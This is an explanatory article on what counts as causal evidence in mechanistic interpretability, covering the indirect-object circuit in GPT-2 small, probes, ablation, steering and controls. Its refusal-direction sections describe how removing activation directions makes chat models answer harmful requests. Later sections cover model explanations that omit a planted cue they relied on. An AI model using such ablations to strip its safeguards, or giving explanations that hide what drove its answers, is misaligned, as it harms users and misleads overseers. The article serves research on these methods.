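# What counts as mechanistic evidence in interpretability: partial mediation, intervention ranges and the step from correlation to cause

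## What is being claimed when a mechanism is said to explain a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so researchers who want to know it have to study the finished network. They record what happens inside it, interfere with parts of it, and argue from the results that some internal part explains some behaviour. For example, they have claimed that a couple of dozen parts of one language model pick out the right name to end a sentence, and that a single pattern of internal activity governs whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request.

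Saying that part of a network explains a behaviour may mean only that the part varies with the behaviour. It may also mean that changing the part changes the behaviour, or that the part does a particular job whenever the network processes ordinary text. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

### From words to a prediction

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most interpretability researchers now use the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Every layer then reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and layers pass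 information to later layers only through these streams.

A layer consists of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The heads work in parallel and move information between positions. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token so far ("attends" to it), collects information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at its own position. The MLP is a bank of simple units called neurons that processes each position separately. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. A component is any internal part that a researcher singles out for study: a neuron, a head, the output of a whole layer, or a direction, meaning a vector in activation space that the researcher takes to stand for one property.

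At the end the model converts the last position's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the logits fix the probabilities. To compare two candidate words, researchers subtract one logit from the other:

logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log [ P(Mary) / P(John) ]

A positive logit difference means that the model rates "Mary" the more probable word.

### A sentence about Mary and John

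The names come from the best-studied example in the field. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because John is already the giver. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The test sentences were generated from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, the mean logit difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The model gave the right name the higher probability 99.3% of the time.

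They claimed in a 2023 conference paper that 26 of the model's 144 heads are responsible for most of the behaviour, and that together these heads carry out a procedure a person could follow: find the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. "Duplicate token heads", active at the second "John", attend to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. "S-inhibition heads" carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the "name mover heads" away from John. The name movers then attend to Mary and copy her name to the output. Four other classes of head support or oppose this process. Researchers call a subset of components like this, with the connections between them, a circuit.

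Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by disabling every head outside it, and the logit difference stayed at 87% of its full value. They also reported that the circuit failed a harder test. If the circuit is complete, knocking the same heads out of the circuit and out of the whole model should damage both equally. They deliberately searched for exceptions and found sets of heads for which the two results differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect.

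### Why call it a mechanism?

Philosophers of science have working definitions of a mechanism, though they have mostly declined to give necessary and sufficient conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mechanisms in Science*). *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives one of the most cited definitions, written with neurobiology and molecular biology in mind. It defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. For example, a neuron releases molecules that cross a gap and bind to receptors, and the next cell changes its voltage. "Regular" means that the mechanism works in the same way under the same conditions, always or for the most part.

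The IOI circuit fits the definition fairly well. The heads are the entities, attending and copying are the activities, the sentence is the start and the logits are the finish. According to Machamer and colleagues, if one writes a mechanism as A → B → C and cannot say what activity an arrow stands for, the explanation has a gap at that arrow. The IOI account has such gaps. Wang and colleagues did not work out how certain heads produce the signal for the position of the first "John", and they did not analyse the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

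On this definition, two models can produce the same outputs from the same inputs through different mechanisms. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differ from each other only in their random training seed. All six get between 98.9% and 99.8% of IOI prompts right. The paper then looks for the smallest set of heads that reliably switches a model's answer when the experimenter swaps in those heads' activations from another prompt. This set has three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other models. The counts are far below 26 because they cover only the heads that suffice to switch the answer, while Wang and colleagues wanted every head that contributes. High accuracy on the task therefore doesn't show how a model does it.

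### Four ways of looking inside

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property from a model's activations. For IOI, one could save the residual stream at the final "to" in thousands of sentences and train a classifier to predict from it whether the answer is the first or second name. Probing does not alter the model's computation.

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The experimenter sets the component's output to zero, to an average or to its value on another input. To ablate a direction, the experimenter subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. Wang and colleagues avoided zero because it is an arbitrary value that later layers may never otherwise receive. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, so a name mover's output still indicated that a name was present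 but not which one.

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the same sentence with Mary as the giver, so the right answer is "John", save the output of one name mover head, and insert it while the model processes the original sentence. The further the logit difference moves towards "John", the more that head contributes to the choice between the names. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that a patch can only trace what differs between the two sentences. If the second sentence had instead replaced the repeated "John" with "Alice", the patch would have picked out components that register whether a name occurs twice.

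Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs. For example, an experimenter could take the average activation at the final token over sentences that end in "Mary" and subtract the average over sentences that end in "John". They could then add a multiple of the difference while the model runs on a new sentence, and check whether the score for "Mary" rises. The experimenter chooses the multiplier, and a large one can push the activation well outside the range the model produces on its own.

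### Seeing, doing and imagining

Probing only observes a model, while the other three methods intervene on it. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into a hierarchy based on this distinction. From lowest to highest, the levels are association (what seeing one thing tells us about another), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in a case already observed had something been different). Information from one level cannot, in general, answer questions at a higher one. For example, a shop cannot work out from sales records alone what doubling the price would do, because past price rises happened under other conditions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality Is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the hierarchy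 to refusal, the trained tendency of chat models to turn down harmful requests.

If activations at some layer predict whether the model will refuse, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. This association does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else about the prompt, such as a hostile tone, that influences both the activations and the refusal.

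Suppose next that changing the activations changes how often the model refuses. Pearl writes the probability of an outcome under such an intervention as P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that the experimenter sets the value of x instead of only observing it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) reports this kind of effect in chat models. Removing one direction from the activations at every layer and token position made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise have refused, and adding the same direction made them refuse harmless ones. This supports a claim about those interventions on those prompts. It doesn't establish whether the direction is the only route to refusal, or whether the result would hold for a new kind of jailbreak. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later reported distinct directions for different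 categories of refusal.

The counterfactual question concerns a single case. If the model complied with a prompt, would a different activation have made it refuse that same prompt? Pearl considers such questions beyond the reach of ordinary experiments, since nobody can observe how patients who received a drug would have fared without it. With a neural network, however, an experimenter can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and read off the new logits. This is possible because, as *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains, the network's activations and output are fully determined once the input and the intervention are fixed.

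Joshi and colleagues are more cautious, holding that patching alone falls short of a counterfactual because a counterfactual also needs a model of how the underlying variables interact and a statement of what stays fixed. The disagreement looks smaller when questions about raw activations are separated from questions about concepts. For raw activations, the network's own equations are the model that Joshi and colleagues ask for, so rerunning the network with the patch answers the question. They are right about concept questions, such as "would it have refused had it recognised the request as harmful?", because someone must first show which change in the activations amounts to that change in recognition and nothing else. In both cases the answer holds only for the prompt tested, and extending it to other prompts takes further evidence.

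### Present, effective, used

The sentence "the name mover heads carry Mary's name to the output" conflates three claims. Such wording is common, and Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers can be read more strongly than their evidence supports.

One claim is that the information is present, meaning that someone could recover the name from the activations. This claim is easy to satisfy, because the word "Mary" is in the prompt and a probe could recover it from the residual stream at the word's position before the first layer runs.

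Another claim is that changing the component changes the behaviour. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on a sentence with three random names, and only a few heads near the end of the model made a large difference. Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head), the name movers, cut the logit difference sharply. But when they knocked out all three together and let the rest of the model respond, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads made up the loss. Whether a component matters therefore depends on what the experimenter changes and what is free to adjust. This is a separate question from whether the component carries all of an effect or only part of it (full or partial mediation). *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) attributes the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind these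 methods, which overlooks a cause whenever a similar one is operating at the same time.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the information in the way described when it processes ordinary inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this sort that Harding proposed in 2023, under which the system must use the information that a pattern of activations bears to perform the task. For IOI, the claim covers the whole procedure, including the step that drops the repeated name, and some of its consequences can be checked without intervening on the model's internals. If the model finds the answer by discarding whichever name occurs twice, mentioning Mary a second time should make it favour the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model favoured the wrong name 23% of the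 time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John in the same place, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence for the duplicate-detection step, though Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of the test without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on the altered sentences.

Other parts of the account have held up less well. Wang and colleagues described the heads that compensated for the missing name movers as backups, which take over only when the regular heads are disabled. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the upstream signal in steps instead of deleting it all at once. Of the ten heads in the IOI circuit that their intervention could reach, seven responded in proportion to the change, with no threshold at which they switched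 on. On their reading, these seven heads counteract the signal even in the intact model, and an ablation only removes that opposition. Both accounts predict that the model will still produce the answer without the name movers, but they disagree about what the compensating heads do in the intact model.

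## Why is a correlation with behaviour not enough?

Joshi and colleagues distinguish how well a probe can read a property from how much changing that property affects the output, so a more accurate probe gives a better estimate of the first but no estimate of the second. The two often diverge, because of the data and the probe as much as the model.

### How a probe succeeds on a property the model ignores

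Some properties can be read directly from the input, as Mary's name could in the IOI prompts. The initial vector for "Paris" is also enough to tell that the word is a noun and roughly where the city is. Later layers don't have to erase this information from the residual stream, so a probe for either property may still work twenty layers later, even if no component reads it.

Properties also travel together. Suppose that a chat model refuses exactly those requests that it registers as harmful, and that its activations at some layer also record whether the request has a hostile tone. Write h = 1 for a harmful request and t = 1 for a hostile one, and let the model refuse whenever this score is positive:

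refusal score = 10h − 5 + 0·t

Now take 1,000 requests, half of them harmful. Of the harmful ones 95% are hostile, and of the harmless ones 5% are.

| Request | Number | Score | Score with t set to 0 | Model's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, hostile | 475 | +5 | +5 | refuses |
| Harmful, polite | 25 | +5 | +5 | refuses |
| Harmless, hostile | 25 | −5 | −5 | answers |
| Harmless, polite | 475 | −5 | −5 | answers |

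A probe that reads only the tone and predicts a refusal whenever it is hostile is right on 95% of the 1,000 requests. Removing tone from the activations doesn't change any score or response. Removing h instead brings every score to −5, and the model refuses none of the requests.

In this example, an observer could separate harm from hostility by looking at the 50 mismatched requests, where refusals follow harm every time. If every harmful request had been hostile and every harmless one polite, no amount of recorded data could have separated the two.

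A researcher can also make the opposite mistake. If the layer recorded harm but not tone, a probe trained to detect hostile tone would still score 95%, because it could read h instead. Deleting the probe's direction would then end all refusals, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that tone drives them.

A probe may also learn to do the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from activations that preserve the input.

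Even when the model uses a property, the probe may find the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces this to sampling noise, which gives even an unused direction a small covariance with the target. When directions vary independently, ordinary linear regression weights each one by its covariance with the target divided by its variance. For example, if a direction the model uses has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and an unused one has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001, their weights are 0.5 and 10. The probe still predicts well, because the unused direction varies too little to change its output much. But steering along the probe's direction moves the activations almost entirely along the unused direction. Penalising large weights largely avoided the problem when the strength of the penalty was chosen by testing which value gave the best interventions. *Decodability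 is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that, for a probe that separates true from false statements, the internal features best aligned with the probe need not be the ones the model uses.

### Control tasks and amnesic probing

To find out how much of a score comes from the probe's own learning, Hewitt and Liang gave their probes a task with no grammar in it. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that is not a transformer, and with part-of-speech tagging, where each word in a sentence gets one of 45 tags. In their control task every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They called the gap between the two results selectivity:

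selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, a selectivity of 4.5 points. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

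*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agreed that probes need controls but objected to this control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy is therefore pure memorisation, and the task is little like language. This objection is fair. Selectivity tests for one fault in a probe, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents it as a test for that fault, but selectivity does not show whether the model uses the property.

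In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property by deleting the property and checking whether behaviour changed. They used BERT, which predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear classifier to read the property from BERT's final vectors and projected out the directions it relied on. They repeated this with new classifiers on what was left until none could beat guessing the most common label. They then used BERT's output layer to predict words from the stripped vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it was predicting, and it got about 94% of them right before any removal.

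| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Named-entity label | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

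The probe found phrase boundaries easily, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. The probe was least accurate on dependency labels, yet removing them reduced BERT's word-prediction accuracy the most. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and importance. The phrase-boundary result applies only to the final layer, and they suspected that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

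The large losses in the lower rows are less reliable evidence. Removing dependency labels meant removing 738 directions from vectors with 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions did nearly as much damage. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) retested three of the six properties. With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of them. With a more precise method, which removes one direction per class, removing the 45 parts of speech lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. This shows that BERT's output layer does use part of speech, but that the fall to 12% overstated how much.

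### High scores on random networks

Another check is to run an entire method on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have done this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. To interpret a dictionary entry, they have a language model describe the text on which the entry is active, then score the description by how well a model can use it to pick out the tokens on which the entry is active.

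Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights of the same mean and variance. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped on the largest model, but the random version did worse on the smallest. Scores fell to about chance only when every occurrence of a token got a new random vector, which also destroyed the structure of the input.

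Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve or even sharpen structure already in the text. They do not conclude that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. In the random networks, entries tended to respond to one token or a handful, while in the trained ones they became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The usual score missed this additional structure in the trained networks.

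*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the language model unchanged and compared fully trained autoencoders with restricted versions, which had parts fixed at random values or held close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 on targeted edits to the model. Those edits are interventions, so a method can pass even an interventional benchmark without having learned much.

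*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of tests, it found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper runs a similar test on a randomly initialised BERT, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Parts of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the 5% significance level, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

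A standard correction would probably remove the correlations, but not every false finding is so easy to remove. The paper therefore proposes training the same probe on B random copies of the network and computing

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT clearly beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. A third experiment used Pythia-160m to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. The token vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation, and the trained layers improved on that only slightly.

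The other layers of BERT may still contain grammatical information. Much of what the probe finds there follows from which words are present, and if we compare the probe only with guessing, we attribute all of it to the model. A probe that does better on BERT than on the random copies shows that training added something, but we still need an intervention to find out whether later layers use it.

### Written explanations have the same limit

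Chat models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but this transcript is itself an output and may not show what caused the answer. Suppose a multiple-choice question includes the remark that a professor favours B, and the model argues for B without mentioning the professor. The model could have written exactly the same transcript whether it relied on the remark or reached B on the merits.

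Asking the question again without the remark is more informative, though it may take several tries if the answers vary. If the model picks something else, the remark mattered, and if it still picks B, the remark was at least not needed. A transcript that does mention the professor needs the same test, since the model might have chosen B anyway. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, written explanations are especially prone to false positives because many plausible stories fit the same behaviour.

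### What correlation is good for

Finding correlations takes less compute than intervening, because a researcher can record activations once and use them to screen thousands of components, whereas each intervention needs a new run of the model. The screening produces candidates and can indicate which interventions are worth trying.

The best example is *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), which uses the logit lens to predict where steering will work. The lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. Billa measured how often the top-scoring token at each layer was already the right answer. He then steered the model towards one of two answers, such as Europe or Asia, by adding the difference between their average activations, and recorded how far the probability of the target answer rose. Across 24 families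 of concepts, the highest lens accuracy and the largest rise in probability had rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Reading every layer with the lens adds about 10% to the compute for a single run, while searching for the best layer by steering takes one run per layer.

On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary trained probe scored above 93% at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect, so its accuracy didn't help identify the layers where steering worked. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found a starker mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, where a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers but the causal effect was concentrated at one.

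The logit lens does better because it measures part of what steering does. If h is the activation, d the steering vector and C the model's output step, then roughly

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering towards "Asia" works when C(d) gives that word a high score. High lens accuracy is a sign that the layer represents the concept in a form the output step can read, but it fails to predict the effect of steering when it doesn't match the C(d) score. For odd and even numbers, lens accuracy peaked at 0.27, but steering moved the probability by less than 0.01 because C(d) ranked more than 13,000 other tokens above "odd".

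The headline correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works, because they are raised by easy cases in which the lens detects almost nothing and steering has almost no effect. Among concepts with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stays at 0.84 or higher on the other three. Across concepts with different prompt formats and numbers of answers, it was only 0.18. All the answers were single tokens.

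*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a particular hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could predict well from position alone. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main results beat that control.

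Such forecasts show that a measurement predicts the outcome of one kind of intervention well on one kind of task. The evidence that steering changes the output comes from the steering runs Billa used to score the forecast, and it applies to a new concept only to the extent that the concept resembles those tested. A correct forecast also does not show that the model uses the direction when nobody is steering it.

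An operator who wants to flag harmful requests for human review can use a probe without knowing why it works. In the worked example, the tone probe would catch 475 of the 500 harmful requests and raise 25 false alarms, although tone plays no part in the model's decision. But the correlation must also hold on future requests. If people learn to ask politely for harmful things, the probe will miss those requests, though the model will still refuse them. Regular checks on fresh data can reveal such a shift, and knowing the cause helps the operator anticipate it. An engineer who wants to change when the model refuses needs to know the cause, because editing the tone would not change any response.

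## What do removing and adding a signal show?

In the worked example, removing the tone signal from the activations left every refusal in place, while removing the harm signal ended them all. A removal test like this checks whether a behaviour needs a signal. The experimenter takes the signal out of runs in which the behaviour occurs and counts how often the behaviour still occurs. An addition test checks whether the signal can produce the behaviour, by putting it into runs that would otherwise lack the behaviour. Researchers often call these two properties necessity and sufficiency. A signal can have either property without the other, because both results depend on what the rest of the network contributes.

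### Two signals, two thresholds

Suppose that two internal signals, a and b, feed a model's decision to refuse. Both equal 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and the model refuses whenever its score is positive. Compare two versions of the model that differ only in how much it takes to trigger a refusal:

low threshold: score = 10a + 10b − 5

high threshold: score = 10a + 10b − 15

| Run | Low threshold | High threshold |
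|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +15, refuses | +5, refuses |
| Harmful request, a removed | +5, refuses | −5, answers |
| Harmless request | −5, answers | −15, answers |
| Harmless request, a added | +5, refuses | −5, answers |

Nobody could distinguish the two versions by their ordinary responses. With the low threshold, a passes the addition test but fails the removal test, because b is enough by itself. With the high threshold, a fails the addition test, because a harmless request lacks b, but passes the removal test.

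A failed removal test therefore doesn't show that a has no effect, since a adds 10 points to the score on every harmful request. Similarly, the heads in GPT-2 small that made up for the missing name movers made the name movers' role hard to detect. A successful removal doesn't show that a is the only signal that matters either, because b passes the same test when the threshold is high. The result of adding a signal also depends on how much is added. Adding twice the usual amount of a to a harmless request gives +5 even with the high threshold, so an experimenter who can choose the multiplier can produce a refusal with a signal that is never enough at its usual strength.

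### Is there one refusal direction?

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* set the pattern for using both tests together, with experiments on 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones, separately for every layer and each token position between the instruction and the reply. They then picked the direction that worked best on another 32 instructions of each kind. It had to end refusals when removed and cause them when added, with little other change in behaviour. The chosen direction passed both tests on 100 new harmful instructions and 100 new harmless ones, and the researchers called it necessary and sufficient for refusal.

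They were more careful about what the direction stands for, and wrote that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In one example that fits this reading, adding the direction made Gemma 7B decline to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A danger signal that some later component turns into a refusal would pass both tests just as well as a signal to refuse.

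In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) distinguishes how easily refusal can be removed from what the decision to refuse depends on. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, removing one direction cut the refusal rate from 25% to zero and left moral judgements almost unchanged. This did not show what the decision depends on, so Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 matched pairs of requests. The results suggest that refusal in OLMo-3 responds to a narrow harm signal rather than the broader moral content that the model uses to judge right and wrong. In Llama, the same kind of patching showed that refusal did respond to broader moral content.

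The claim that a single direction mediates refusal has held up less well than the two tests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* fitted 11 directions to different kinds of request that a model should decline or question, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that assume the model has a body. The test set contained equal numbers of prompts that the unsteered model refused and answered. In Gemma-2-9B, adding any one of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 92%, on harmful and harmless prompts alike. But removing any one of them reversed few refusals of harmful prompts, at most 4% for ten of the directions and 14% for the other. Removing a direction fitted to a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%. This resembles the low-threshold model, in which each signal can trigger a refusal but none is needed. The pattern was weaker in Qwen-7B, where two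 of the 11 directions each reversed more than half of the refusals when removed.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of averaging. They trained each direction so that removing it would stop refusals without changing replies to harmless requests, and adding it would cause refusals. In every model they tested, they found up to five perpendicular directions that could be mixed in any positive proportions to give another refusal direction. The weakest mixtures became less effective as they added more directions.

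Several directions can pass a removal test because the model needs all of them, as with the high threshold, or because they are not separate. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular directions weakened the other in later layers, since those layers compute their outputs from the altered activations. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several whose removal still disabled refusal more often than removing a random direction did. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of these together worked better than removing the direction obtained by averaging. Removing one well-chosen direction is often enough to disable refusal, but this does not show that refusal has only one route through the model.

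### From a probe to a removal

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) studied one behaviour in Llama-3.3-70B using a probe, an addition test and a removal test. The test items were 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values chat models learn in training, for example by asking for the wrong tone in an ordinary message. Llama responded to 42 with a clarifying question and answered the other 58. Five other language models labelled each response, and Jalal-Kamali used the most common label.

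The probe used the activation at the last token of the prompt, before Llama had written anything, to predict whether Llama would ask a question. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, so with 100 examples a probe can fit any set of labels perfectly. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored the probe only on requests outside its training data, and repeated the procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. Accuracy, weighted so that guessing gives 50%, rose from 63% at the first layer to between 83% and 87% from layer 36 onwards. From layer 16 onwards, accuracy was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 shuffled runs.

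Some of this accuracy came from the prompts. The same kind of probe reached 72% on the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. Vague requests often lead to clarifying questions, and the small model's activations also encode this vagueness. The remaining 14 points may reflect something about the larger model's decision, or only its more detailed representation of the same prompts.

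For the addition test, Jalal-Kamali used half of the requests to compute a direction, taking the average activation at layer 40 over requests that led to a question and subtracting the average over the rest. The test used the other 50 requests.

| Multiplier | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | +3 | +6 | +12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests met with a question | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

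The paper's headline figure, a change from 0% to 86%, compares steering in two opposite directions. Without steering, the rate was 40%, so steering raised it from 40% to 86%. The largest steering vectors had about the same norm as a typical activation at that layer, although the responses stayed fluent. The sweep did not include a random direction for comparison, but a general disturbance is unlikely to explain the results, because steering one way raised the rate, steering the other way lowered it, and stronger steering produced larger changes.

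For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out of the activations at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add it back. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the experiment with the two halves of the data swapped.

| Requests met with a question, of 50 | No removal | Fitted direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 21 | 9 | 19 |
| Second split | 23 | 5 | 23 |

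In the first split, removing the fitted direction made 14 responses stop being questions and 2 become questions. In the second, 18 stopped being questions and none became questions. Removing a random direction changed the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in the first split and 44 in the second, so it did affect the output, but it hardly affected whether Llama asked a question. The directions fitted to the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, so the result does not depend on one half giving a good direction by chance.

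Across both splits, removing the direction cut the number of questions from 44 to 14. This is good evidence that the direction matters on requests like these, but weaker evidence that it represents a decision to ask rather than the vagueness that the small model also detected.

### What should the direction beat?

Researchers often infer that an effect is specific to one direction by comparing that direction with random ones. For example, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that random directions of the same length produced no clear change in how often models declined to answer, and concluded that the effect depends on the direction and not on the size of the intervention. The comparison does make it unlikely that an arbitrary intervention of that size would work. However, a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost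 anything the network computes with, so the comparison is a weak test of specificity.

A single random direction may not be neutral either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. At the lower strength, the fitted direction still had a much larger effect, moving the outcome 24 points up or 18 points down relative to the random direction.

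The choice of comparison direction can also change the conclusion. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested steering with function vectors, which are directions that stand for a task such as translating a word, and scaled every comparison direction to the same length. In Llama, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.82, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, the target vector scored 0.54, but three non-random comparison directions scored between 0.61 and 0.67, so the effect was not specific to the target task's vector. If the only comparison had been the random direction, which scored 0.18, the effect would normally have passed as specific.

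In a stricter comparison, the experimenter scrambles the labels, fits a new direction by the same procedure and intervenes with that. This removes only the information the original direction is supposed to capture. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both random directions and shuffled labels as controls. Adding a direction for the incentives in a simple game reversed 78% to 99% of a model's decisions, compared with 10% to 30% for a random direction of the same length. But directions fitted to shuffled incentive labels also drove one of the channels that linked the content of the game to the answer letter.

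### A planted cue

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) applied such controls to a cause the experimenter had planted. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. This cue raised the rate of choosing X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B.

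The models then had to complete the line "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Their explanations mentioned the expert in 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases respectively. As with the professor's remark in the earlier example, a model that didn't mention the expert might have made no use of the cue while writing the explanation, or might have used it without naming it. To look for signs of use inside the models, Eftekharizadeh compared each prompt with one in which the expert favoured a different wrong option, X′, while keeping X as the answer to be explained. Three common kinds of evidence at first seemed to show that the models used the cue.

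Attribution ranks components by how much of an effect each one carries. In Qwen3-1.7B, the top 24 components carried 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as random components of the same type from the same layers. This could mean that a small group of components handles the cue, but components that matter for writing any fluent text would also score well. On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required in advance. The effect was also 0.57 times its own spread, below the required 2.0.

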